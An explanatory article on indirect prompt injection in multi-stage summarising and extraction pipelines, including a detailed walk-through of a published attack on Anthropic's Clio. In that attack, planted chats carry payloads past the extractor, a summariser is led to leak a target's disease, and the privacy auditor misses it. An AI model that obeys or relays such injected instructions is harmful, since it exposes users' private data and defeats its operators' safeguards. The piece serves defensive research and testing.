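# Prompt injection in summarising and extracting pipelines: how injected instructions survive successive stages and why they depend on the model

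## Prompt injection in pipelines that summarise and extract

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker writes text, called the payload, that the model should only process but instead treats as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the payload reaches the model through a document, message or web page that a third party wrote.

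Many organisations now send strangers' text through several models in a row. One picks out the key points, another condenses them, and a later one publishes the result or acts on it. Each model call is a stage that takes the previous stage's output and produces the next stage's input. Fooling one model once is often not enough to do damage, but an attack may not need to fool the model that reads the document first.

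The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In November of that year, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) showed that simple handwritten inputs could make GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model, abandon the task its developer had set or reveal the developer's instructions. The attacker in that paper was a malicious user. A few months later, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks in which the user is innocent and the instructions are planted in content that the application fetches. These attacks worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat as well as on test applications. Such an attacker needs little skill and almost no control over the model.

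### Why a model has no firm boundary

Older technologies had the same problem, and engineers mostly fixed it. The telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so the right whistle could pass for a command. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts how a standard introduced in the 1980s fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command in advance, so that the database can never run what the user types as a command.

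Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A developer's instruction and a stranger's document enter the model as one run of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token. Nothing in that operation separates commands from data. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, or mark the untrusted part. Both lower the odds of an attack working, but neither builds that separation into the model's operation.

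Most systems wrap each piece of text in a label for its role, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests how much these labels matter. It wraps identical passages of web text in each of five labels and trains a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label surrounds a passage. Because the words are the same under every label, the classifier can learn only the label's effect on that activity. The paper then applies the classifier to a conversation about gardening. Passages in which the model reasoned to itself scored 85% as reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text. Changing or removing the labels made almost no difference, so the scores depended almost entirely on how the text sounded.

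That case study used one small open model, though the same pattern appeared in others. Confusion about roles also predicted whether injections succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model's confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Models therefore often resist injections, but they have no mechanism that guarantees it.

### Three pipelines

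Suppose a company runs a chatbot and wants to know what people use it for, but has millions of conversations, too many for anyone to read. An extractor, a model that pulls set items such as a topic or a date out of a text, processes each conversation. Software then groups similar results, and a summariser, a model that condenses one or more texts into a shorter one, describes each group for an analyst. Anthropic built Clio, its tool for studying how people use Claude, on roughly this plan. Each user supplies a tiny share of the text but can write anything in that share.

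A document-processing pipeline takes in invoices, CVs or web pages, and an extractor fills the fields of a database or passes its findings to an agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as email or a file system. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, one of which contains hidden text aimed at the scoring model. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five questions on the printed page and a sixth that only text-extraction software could read. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but still solved the sixth problem correctly. A person checking the page by eye would not have known where the extra answer came from.

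A CV reaches the model because the candidate submitted it, but a web page usually has to rank high enough in a search to be retrieved first. Retrieval is therefore a stage that can stop an attack before any model reads the injected text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes retrieval as the bottleneck of indirect injection and points out that earlier tests often skipped it by giving the model the malicious text directly.

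The remaining pipeline is easy to overlook because it has no obvious outside reader. An agent on a long job accumulates messages, files and tool results until they no longer fit in the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. The harness (the program that assembles the model's input and runs its tools) then triggers compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the history. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) traced this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found the same basic loop in most popular agents. Each later compaction summarises text that includes the previous summary.

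The full record usually still exists in storage, but going back to it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens of history to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes, and an agent that started from the full history would have to repeat this for every query. So by the fifth hour, the agent may have only half a line, in a summary of a summary, about a web page it read in the first hour, or nothing at all.

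Some harnesses drop old messages or bulky tool results instead of summarising them, and keep the rest word for word. Any injection in the text they keep therefore stays intact.

### What the stages throw away

Suppose a customer writes to a shop: "My blue kettle came on 3 March with a cracked lid, and my sister, who is visiting from Leeds, wants you to know she liked the old box better." The extractor records the product, problem and date as "kettle, cracked lid, 3 March". It leaves out the kettle's colour, and it also leaves out the sister's visit and her opinion of the box because there is no field for them.

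The summariser gets this record along with four hundred others and writes that many customers reported kettles damaged on delivery in early March. The summary leaves out the lid, the exact date and the individual customer. Ordinary facts that fitted a field lasted longest, while the extractor had already dropped the remark about the box, the only part of the message that addressed the reader directly.

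Real pipelines are less tidy than this. If the extractor has a field for "other comments", the sister will appear in the output, perhaps in her own words. But the losses can be severe even when a model is told exactly what to keep. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that the result would be used only to check whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, its answers were close to random guessing. The test used an extreme number of dull, interchangeable items, so it is weak evidence about whether one striking sentence would survive.

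### Obeying, passing on and inheriting

A model can obey an injected instruction or pass it on to a later stage, and saying only that the injection "worked" or "failed" obscures this difference, even though the two outcomes call for different fixes. In Howard's quiz, the two assistants that solved the sixth problem obeyed the injection. An extractor asked to list the quiz's problems for a database would list all six and solve none, doing its job correctly but also passing the injection on. If a tutoring agent opened the database a week later and solved every problem in it, that agent would obey the injection without having seen the suspicious document it came from.

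A security test that checks only whether the extractor obeys the injected instruction would pass this pipeline. Published work has this gap. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports a test of 13 models on summarising web pages, in which researchers checked each response by hand for whether the model followed the injected instruction instead of summarising, and whether it pointed out the injection. Those checks are sensible for a single model, but a summary that warns of an injection and quotes it in full would look like a success, even though the next stage would receive the payload intact.

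An attack on a later stage therefore needs survival as well as obedience. Survival means that the injected text, or the value it carries, is still present in a stage's output. Take a chain with an extractor, a summariser and an agent, and suppose (the numbers are made up) that the payload has an even chance of surviving each of the first two and an even chance of moving the agent if it arrives. Then the attack succeeds one time in eight:

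P(success) = P(survives extractor) × P(survives summariser) × P(agent obeys)

Each factor is conditional on the steps before it, and a tester cannot safely estimate them from separate experiments, because the text that reaches the agent is no longer what the attacker wrote. An injection may also fail to survive because the summariser obeys it, drops its task and produces something strange that gives the next stage nothing to use. In other cases obedience helps the injection survive. Greshake and colleagues described injections that get a model to copy them into a memory shared with other applications, where a later model reads them.

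Every stage in a long chain rewords what it reads, which may give some protection against injected instructions. Ye and colleagues provide some support for this. They had a model rephrase a set of attacks that relied on imitating a trusted voice, keeping the argument but removing the marks of style, and the attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A summariser does something similar to everything that passes through it.

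This is decent evidence that wording matters, but rather weaker evidence that summarising is a defence. The attacks targeted chat models, and the rephrasing model was instructed to strip out style, whereas a summariser is instructed to keep whatever looks important. Names, dates and quotations often pass through a summary unchanged, and a harness that selects text instead of summarising it keeps all the original wording of what it selects. Summarising can also obscure attribution, the record of who wrote a piece of text. A reworded payload appears to be the pipeline's own writing, and in the worst case, called laundering, the summary records it as the user's own words.

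### What the attacker controls

A threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do. In the usual one for these pipelines, the attacker controls some of the input text but cannot change the code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The attacker often does not know which model runs at each stage, and so relies on transfer, where an injection that works on one model also works on another.

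Published tests tend to give attackers more advantages than the usual threat model does. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Each attacker controlled a fixed portion of one outside source, such as an email or a file, which fits the usual threat model well. But attackers could also read the whole conversation leading up to the attack, knew the exact action they had to trigger, and watched the model respond. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

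Someone attacking a company's internal summaries sees much less, and may never learn what the summariser wrote. They may still be willing to keep trying, since sending another message or uploading another document takes little effort. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so a run of failed tool calls in the logs can be an early sign of an attack.

### What an attack success rate counts

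Nearly all the evidence in this field comes as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reached their goal. Researchers disagree about both what counts as a success and which attempts to include.

Studies differ in what they count as a successful attack. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), which tests a way of training models to keep data apart from instructions, counts every adversarial prompt where the model follows the injected instruction. In 32 of the 41 scenarios used by Dziemian and colleagues, the model also had to give the user a final answer that passed a separate check, which always required hiding the harmful action it had taken. An attack that the model revealed in its reply could therefore count as a success in the first study but not in those 32 scenarios.

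The denominator of an attack success rate matters as much as the numerator. The competition produced 8,648 successful attacks from 271,588 attempts, a success rate of 3.2%. Participants formally submitted only 67,634 of those attempts for judging, and dividing by that number instead gives 12.8%, about four times as high. Dziemian and colleagues count all attempts, and on that basis success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models.

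The success rate also depends on the number of tries. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that five attack tasks against a 2024 version of Claude succeeded 57% of the time on average. With 25 tries at each task, the average rose to 80%. If every task had had a 57% chance of success on each try, 25 tries would have made success practically certain, so some tasks must have been far harder than others, which the average doesn't show.

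In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that if an attack works with probability p on one try, it works at least once in K independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1% and K = 392, a number of tries they take from a published study, this probability is 98%. Their examples are jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules, but the same formula applies to a pipeline that repeatedly accepts untrusted documents.

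They also show how the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can distort a comparison. Suppose attacks succeed exactly half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. If the judge tends to miss successes on the first system and to count failures as successes on the second, its errors alone can produce reported success rates of 46% and 60%.

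This problem is worse with recent models, because attacks now succeed so rarely that the test setting can determine whether the measured rate is zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios of a browser test. On a more general test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. These are large improvements, but a model with a true attack success rate of 2% would still pass all 129 scenarios about one time in fourteen, even if the scenarios were independent trials.

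## Mapping the stages: the published attack on Clio

Most of the success rates above describe one model reading one hostile text. Anyone assessing a whole pipeline needs to map it before testing it, recording what each stage reads, what it writes and what it ought to remove.

Anthropic's Clio is a good system to practise on because its design and main prompts are public (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Two years after publication, three researchers from outside Anthropic built a working copy from that description and attacked it.

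### Clio's four stages

An analyst starts with a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Tamkin and colleagues call the answer a facet. Four stages then turn the conversations into output the analyst is allowed to read.

| Stage | Reads | Writes | Should remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor (a small model) | One whole conversation | An answer of at most two sentences | Names, places, phone numbers and all other proper nouns |
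| Clustering (an embedding model and ordinary software) | The extractor's answers | Groups of similar answers | Groups with too few conversations or accounts |
| Summariser (a larger model) | 50 answers from one group, and 50 from just outside it for contrast | A short name and a two-sentence description | Private details that got past the extractor |
| Auditor (a larger model) | The name and description only | A privacy score from 1 to 5 | Descriptions that score 1 or 2 |

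An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so software can group them. Clio also sorts its clusters into a hierarchy for easier browsing, but analysts can still read the original clusters, so the hierarchy adds no protection.

The extraction stage processes most of the text. Tamkin and colleagues put the total cost of a run of 100,000 conversations at $48.81, of which $45 goes on extraction. That explains why they used a small, cheap model, Claude 3 Haiku, for this stage and kept the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet for later ones. Many pipelines also use a small model for extraction to save money, so their least capable model handles strangers' text in its original form.

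Every entry in the right-hand column concerns privacy, and no stage is meant to remove instructions addressed to a model. Tamkin and colleagues mention adversaries mainly as people who might hide their misuse of Claude from Clio. They do not discuss adversaries who plant conversations to control what Clio writes.

The map also shows that the auditor never receives a conversation or an extractor's answer. It can judge whether the two sentences it is given look private, but it cannot check where a detail came from or how many users it applies to.

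Tamkin and colleagues say the summariser is instructed to leave out private information, but the summariser prompt in their appendix contains no such instruction. It includes several requests for specific descriptions, since vague ones are no use for spotting abuse. The live prompt may have been different. Either way, an assessor should fill in the last column from the prompts themselves, not from a description of them.

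The layers worked well with ordinary users. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information by Clio's own scale. After extraction, the figure was about 1.5%, and no cluster description fell into the unacceptable range. But those users had no reason to interfere with the result, so the test covered accidental leaks but not attacks.

Tamkin and colleagues also compared 200 conversations by hand with the extractor's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the extractor left out some requests and typically kept the more harmful ones. Clio's prompts instruct the extractor to give detail about harmful content, so its designers wanted this, but alarming text may therefore have a better chance of surviving than dull text.

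### What the attack had to get past

In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) imagine an attacker who knows someone's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to know which disease they have. The person has mentioned the disease in a conversation with Claude, which the attacker cannot see. However, the attacker can hold their own conversations with Claude, which Clio may also analyse, and can read the cluster descriptions Clio produces.

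The planted chats carried a payload with one part aimed at the extractor and another aimed at the summariser, and the extractor had to copy out the second part word for word. The extractor also had to include the disease in its output, but the attacker had no influence over that because the disease appeared in somebody else's conversation.

Next, the planted chats had to be in the same cluster as the target's. Embedding models do not follow instructions, so the attacker could only make the planted chats similar to the target's by using details already known about the target.

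The minimum cluster size should have stopped the attack at this stage, because it exists to prevent Clio from describing one person. But it only protects someone if the attacker doesn't control the rest of the group, and here the attacker supplied all but one of the conversations needed to reach the minimum. The target supplied the last. Ted points out in *Research highlight*, a post on a privacy research blog, that this is an old attack. Privacy researchers have known for decades that k-anonymity, the rule that every published group must contain at least k people, fails when an attacker can add members.

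Finally, the summariser had to follow its part of the payload and put the target's medical history into the description. The payload therefore had to survive the extractor, and the summariser had to obey it. The extractor also had to obey it to some extent, since it was not prompted to copy a stranger's words exactly.

### What happened on four families of models

Annamalai and colleagues ran their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, on 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with AI assistants. They added one target at a time from a set of 100. Each target was a realistic message that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about an invented patient with one of 47 diseases.

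They repeated the experiment with Claude and with three families of models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA. In each case a small model did the extracting and a larger one from the same family did the summarising. To see how well an attacker could guess without Clio, they also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the known facts and the list of diseases and asked for its best guess, which was right for 22% of targets.

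| Share of the 100 targets, in % | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor's answer revealed the disease | 73 | 39 | 51 | 49 |
| Planted chats joined the target's cluster | 89 | 46 | 52 | 43 |
| Attacker named the disease, using a text search | 71 | 37 | 37 | 34 |
| Attacker named the disease, using a language model | 81 | 44 | 42 | 39 |
| Attacker answered when allowed to abstain | 65 | 19 | 20 | 17 |

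The top row shows what the extractors let through from the target's own message when there was no attack. Even the best extractor revealed the disease in 39% of cases. The prompt listed names and places among the things to leave out but did not mention illnesses, so revealing the disease did not clearly violate the instructions. Age and gender also got through, with the Claude extractor keeping the target's gender in 53% of cases and age in 22%.

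Clustering varied widely between model families even though every run used the same embedding model, so the difference must come from the text that the extractors passed on. A good extractor protects the later stages partly by giving answers so general that an attacker has little to match.

In the third and fourth rows, the attacker searched the cluster descriptions for the known facts and then for a disease. A language model did this better than a plain text search because it could match "elderly man" to a 90-year-old. When the search found nothing, the attacker guessed. The 39% success rate, against a baseline of 22%, therefore includes both leaked diseases and correct guesses.

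A little algebra separates them. The calculation is a rough estimate made for this purpose and does not come from Annamalai and colleagues. Let p be the share of targets whose disease the attacker really learned from Clio, and suppose that guessing works equally well on all the others:

p + (1 − p) × 0.22 = success rate

The success rate for Claude is 0.39, so p = (0.39 − 0.22) / 0.78, or about 0.22, which matches the guessing rate only by coincidence. For Qwen, p is about 0.76, for Gemma 0.28 and for LLaMA 0.26. On this estimate, Claude, the model family Clio uses, leaked the disease of roughly one target in five, and Qwen leaked three in four.

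The estimate assumes that guessing succeeds independently of leaking. This may be wrong, because a target with a very typical illness could be both easier to guess and easier to expose. The assumption can be checked because Annamalai and colleagues also ran the text search with permission to abstain, so that the attacker answered only when a description revealed the disease. The same algebra applied to the text search predicts that the attacker would answer for 15% of targets with Claude, 19% with Gemma, 19% with LLaMA and 63% with Qwen. The actual rates were 17%, 19%, 20% and 65%, so the assumption holds up well.

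The remaining answers were almost always right. The attacker made no errors with Gemma, LLaMA or Claude, and one with Qwen, where the extractor had recorded the wrong disease. The averages understate the danger from an attacker who knows which answers to trust, because that attacker can discard the guesses.

*Cliopatra* reports that the attack extracts medical histories in 17% of cases with Claude, the only one of the four model families that Clio uses. The "up to 65% of cases" in the abstract is the figure for Qwen. Success rates also depend on how good the guesser is. When Annamalai and colleagues gave the guesser some worked examples, its own score rose from 22% to 36%, and the text-search attack's score on Claude rose from 34% to 44%. By the same algebra, the share that really leaked if anything fell slightly, from 15% to 13%.

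Annamalai and colleagues wrote a separate payload for each model family (listed in their appendices), so the table cannot be used to rank the models. They did not try one family's payload on another, and they leave transfer to future work. A low number could therefore mean that a model resists injections or that its payload was a poor fit. In a later variant with the same models but different payloads, the share of targets leaked rose from 23% to 44% for LLaMA and fell from 37% to 13% for Gemma.

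Clio's prompts may also favour Claude, since Anthropic wrote them for Claude. Annamalai and colleagues suggest this as the reason for its better result.

The attack also works outside medicine. In a small follow-up, the targets were 100 messages asking for a web application, each containing a secret key of random characters. With the Claude models, the attacker recovered 56 of the keys. The other 44 were lost at extraction, and the later stages leaked every key that reached them, so in this test the outcome depended on the extractor. The 56% rate is a poor guide to how often real keys would leak, because the target messages asked for the key to appear unchanged, which must have helped it survive.

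### Why the auditor missed it

Annamalai and colleagues left the auditor out of the main experiment and tested it separately. They asked two models to score the 163 clusters from which the attacker had confidently read a disease. One model was from the same family as the rest of the pipeline, and the other was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither flagged any cluster, and more than half of the clusters received 5 out of 5, the score for text with no identifying details.

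Tamkin and colleagues had found their auditor 98% accurate. Both results can be true because the two tests contained different kinds of leak. In the earlier test of 1,237 examples, the private ones were real cluster descriptions to which Anthropic had added fictional details such as names and addresses. The attack produced descriptions with an age, a gender, some symptoms and a disease. The reasons given in the auditors' output for the high scores were that the descriptions contained no names and the conditions were common.

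The auditors' ratings were defensible by the standard in their prompt. They were instructed to judge whether a text could identify someone, and one of the prompt's examples gives the top score to a conversation about a user's severe suicidal thoughts. A description of a man's age and illness doesn't identify him by itself. It becomes a leak when the reader already knows which man it must be, and an auditor that sees only the description has no information about what the reader knows.

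Annamalai and colleagues argue that this counts as a leak, because Tamkin and colleagues promised much more than the removal of names. Anthropic's later documents support their argument. Its 2026 threat model counts inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition as a privacy harm. The auditor was checking for a narrower range of harms than Anthropic's own definition covers.

A human reviewer might have been suspicious of a cluster that described one patient in such detail, so Annamalai and colleagues tried a variant whose output would look harmless. At most 15% of the resulting descriptions contained the target's age, gender or symptoms, compared with all of them before, and the attacker could still read off the disease. The researchers expect such descriptions to pass human inspection but report no test with human reviewers.

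### Larger datasets and larger clusters

Clio normally handles hundreds of thousands of conversations, so a dataset of 1,000 is tiny. When Annamalai and colleagues enlarged it, the attack on the Claude models weakened quickly. The attacker confidently recovered the disease of 26% of targets with 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. (The starting figure is higher than before because the attacker now knew five symptoms.) More conversations produce more clusters, so the planted chats more often ended up in a different cluster from the target.

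Two targets out of 100 is a small sample for a claim of perfect precision. Still, both answers were correct, and Annamalai and colleagues argue that a privacy system has to protect everyone in the data, not just the average person. That is the usual standard in privacy research. The drop from 26% to 2% also matters to a company deciding what to fix first.

The minimum cluster size probably matters more. The experiments assumed a minimum of 50 conversations. Anthropic has not published the number it uses, but Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes an Anthropic video in which the stated goal is that no cluster represents fewer than 1,000 users. In its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic promises only that each insight will represent "a meaningful diversity of users".

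A minimum of 1,000 accounts would make the attack harder in two ways. The attacker would need nearly 1,000 accounts, whereas the copy of Clio counted only conversations. The summariser also receives just 50 answers from each cluster, so in a cluster of 1,000 it would receive the target's answer about 5% of the time. Annamalai and colleagues tested part of this by planting 1,000 chats among 100,000. With the Claude models, these joined the target's cluster in 9% of cases. The combined chance that they join the cluster and the summariser receives the target's answer is therefore less than half a percent, and the summariser might still ignore the payload.

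Other differences between the copy and the real system are harder to judge. Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced it as the summariser. The extractor was still Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, whereas Tamkin and colleagues planned to move Clio to newer models as they appeared. Newer models generally resist injection better, but nobody has published a test of this attack on them. Every synthetic target also stated an age, a gender, symptoms and a disease in one short message, which real users often don't do.

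### Anthropic's response

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic before publishing. By their account, Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the overall risk, and listed mitigations it was exploring. These included better filtering of sensitive content at the extractor and the summariser, and restricting access to Clio.

Access has since widened. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR designed their own studies, each covering roughly 250,000 conversations. Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and Anthropic has published the cluster descriptions from the pilot. Ted had earlier suggested that Clio might not need stronger guarantees in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly, but that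 reason no longer holds for these studies.

The threat model that accompanies the pilot does include planted conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes such an attack as possible, but with an effort far out of proportion to the reward. The attacker would not know the researchers' question or the period from which Anthropic would draw conversations, since Anthropic publishes the period only afterwards. The planted chats would have to be selected at random from a very large volume of traffic, form a big enough cluster, and get past both the auditor and the Anthropic staff who read every description.

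Random sampling is the strongest of these arguments. If Clio sampled one conversation in a hundred (an invented figure), the target's conversation would be missing from 99 runs out of 100, however many chats the attacker planted.

The argument about secrecy is weaker. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance. This is plausible because the partnerships began in February 2026 and the conversations came from April and May. Anthropic considered a malicious researcher who might slip something into the study's questions, but not one who might also plant conversations. Annamalai and colleagues conclude that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert huge numbers of conversations, which they say malicious actors already do routinely.

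Anthropic also commissioned an audit from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks and could not identify any user. This result is reassuring about the published descriptions but provides little evidence about injection, because the auditors received finished output from past conversations and had no opportunity to plant anything in them.

However, the auditors did find that some descriptions contained phrases distinctive enough to reveal which software tool the users had been running, and they confidently linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The tool's wording had passed through the live system's extractor and summariser without anyone trying to get it through. Anthropic does not regard this as a privacy violation, since it exposes no person or small group. But text that many conversations share can evidently survive both stages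 in recognisable form.

In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially and to generate descriptions that keep less of the original's distinctive phrasing. Both changes should also make the attack on Clio harder, although Anthropic presents them as a fix for the problem with tool names. It has not reported testing either change against planted chats.

### A guarantee that does not depend on the model

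All of Clio's protections rely on models following instructions or on attackers finding the work too hard. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, built by Google researchers, that relies on neither and uses differential privacy instead.

A method is differentially private if adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of any possible output, so that nobody can learn much about that record by studying the output. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much change is allowed, with smaller values giving stronger privacy: for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs E, the method M must satisfy

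Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

where δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure.

Urania meets this condition by limiting what passes between stages. It adds random noise when it computes the cluster centres and when it counts each cluster's members, and it drops clusters whose noisy count is too low. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. The summariser receives those keywords but no sentences written by a user or an extractor.

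A payload aimed at the summariser therefore cannot reach it. An injection might still make the first model choose odd keywords, but the guarantee holds however the model behaves, because the noise limits the effect of any single conversation on the result.

Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack on a deliberately exposed version of Urania, whose keyword list included every disease. At ε = 25, the attacker's confident answers were right 51% of the time with Qwen, 15% with Gemma, 35% with LLaMA and 48% with Claude. Against Clio, the attacker's confident answers had always been right. Urania's noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description, so the attacker could no longer tell a real leak from a false one. The protection was much weaker at ε = 50, where the attacker was again always right with Qwen.

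These settings are very loose. At ε = 25 the formal limit e^ε is about 72 billion, which guarantees almost nothing, so the protection in this test came from how the noise happened to fall, not from the theorem. Annamalai and colleagues chose such values to compare Urania with Clio's auditor and do not recommend them. The guarantee also applies to single conversations, so someone who discusses the same illness in twenty conversations gets less protection than the stated ε suggests.

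Urania's differential privacy reduces the detail in its output. Annamalai and colleagues report that this output is substantially worse on several measures, even at weak privacy settings, and they single out its coverage of topics. Google nevertheless uses Urania. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applies it to people's requests for AI-generated images and notes that evaluators preferred its summaries to non-private ones. Both findings can be true if common keywords produce clear summaries while less common topics disappear. Other researchers are trying to reduce the loss of detail. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods, including Urania, that all offer strict differential privacy.

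Whether the loss is acceptable depends on what the pipeline is for. A report on the most popular uses of a chatbot can leave out rare topics. But Anthropic also uses Clio to find new kinds of abuse, and a small, strange cluster may be what the analyst needs to see.

Differential privacy limits what one conversation can change, but an attacker who plants injections in hundreds of conversations can still push a topic up the list or create a false trend. In its threat model, Anthropic classes this as a matter of research integrity and sets it aside as impractical. A false trend could do more damage than a leaked detail if a company changes a product or bans accounts based on its summaries.

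## Testing the first stage: how summarisers and extractors respond

In the attack on Clio, the extractor's output largely determined what the later stages could leak. The first model in a pipeline is often the only one that reads untrusted text in its original form, so a security test should start by finding out what an injection makes that model write or leave out.

### How to test one stage

The tester needs two copies of each document, identical except that one contains the injection. Without the clean copy, the tester may blame the injection for something the model does anyway. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of injection detectors, checks whether attacks work by having two small open models summarise injected documents. Its signs of success include an emoji or a reply in another language. Models sometimes produce these without an injection, so the study also runs the clean documents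 and subtracts the rate at which the signs appear there. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), the sign was a marker word that never appeared in a clean run on any of four models, so every appearance counted as a real success.

Clean runs also show whether the stage does its ordinary job. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) attacks Jev, a model that chooses from a list of actions. In two of its experiments, a case counts only if Jev picks a safe action in at least three of five clean runs. The study also fixes the model's version and mixes clean calls with injected ones, so a change in the service during testing would affect both.

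The tester should define success before reading any output. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers repeatedly gave a model the same harmful requests, unchanged. The success rate was 100% when they counted every answer without refusal phrases as a success, and 50% when another model judged the answers. Their own informal reading suggested 42%. The test concerned jailbreaks, but a summary with no obvious sign of obedience to an injected instruction raises the same difficulty.

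The definition of a successful injection can change even within one study. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of web pages, most with an injection found on a real site. In one experiment, models acted as browsing assistants, and any move towards the injected instruction counted as following it, even a failed attempt. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 5 followed injections on at least 20% of pages. In another experiment, an injection succeeded only if it achieved the attacker's whole goal, and the original injections did so on 2% of tasks. The two experiments also used different tasks and tools, so the definition explains only part of the gap.

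It helps to record separately whether a summariser or extractor obeys the injection, warns about it, leaves out something important, or fails to produce a usable answer. The tester should also note whether the payload is still in the output, since a later stage may obey it. One summary can show several of these outcomes.

One run of each document is not enough, because the same input can produce different outputs. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports three runs of the same 60 attacks on an agent. The overall success rate was fairly stable, but the number of successful attacks changed between runs in 14 of the 30 categories. This is unsurprising with only two attacks per category, and is a good reason to distrust detailed breakdowns of small tests. If an attack fails in all of n independent runs, its true success rate is at most about 3/n (at 95% confidence), or 3% after a hundred failures.

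CAISI also recommends reporting results separately for each attack goal, because an average gives the same weight to a harmless email and the theft of a user's files.

Omissions are the hardest outcome to spot, since nothing strange appears in the summary. One can check for them by listing in advance the facts that any good summary of the document must include, then looking for those facts in the outputs from both copies. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) automates part of this work. It changes one fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the model's probability of writing the same summary. If the probability hardly changes, the summary likely does not depend on that fact. The method distinguished omitted facts from included ones on four open models, although the source's wording affected the scores. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

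### 5,200 summaries of real web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* applies a simple version of this test to injections already on the web. Its researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. More than half were meant to make a model produce rubbish. Others were meant to stop the reuse of personal data or copyrighted work, expose automated visitors, or win praise for a product.

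Most of the injections were copies of a few templates, so the researchers removed duplicates and drew 100 distinct ones at random. They gave 13 models each page in four formats, asked for a summary, and checked all 5,200 responses by hand. The models followed the injection in 81 responses (1.6%).

| Models | Followed the injection | Pointed it out | Failed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3 models, up to 8 billion parameters) | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
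| Medium (5 models, 8 to 70 billion) | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large (3 models, 70 billion or more) | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed (2 models of unpublished size) | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

Small models, which many pipelines use for extraction, did worst. Otherwise, size explains little. The medium models did slightly better than the large ones, with 12 successful injections in 2,000 runs against 14 in 1,200, but these counts are small, and one of the three large models, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024.

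In six cases the model identified the injected instruction but followed it anyway, for example by warning about the page and then supplying the requested output.

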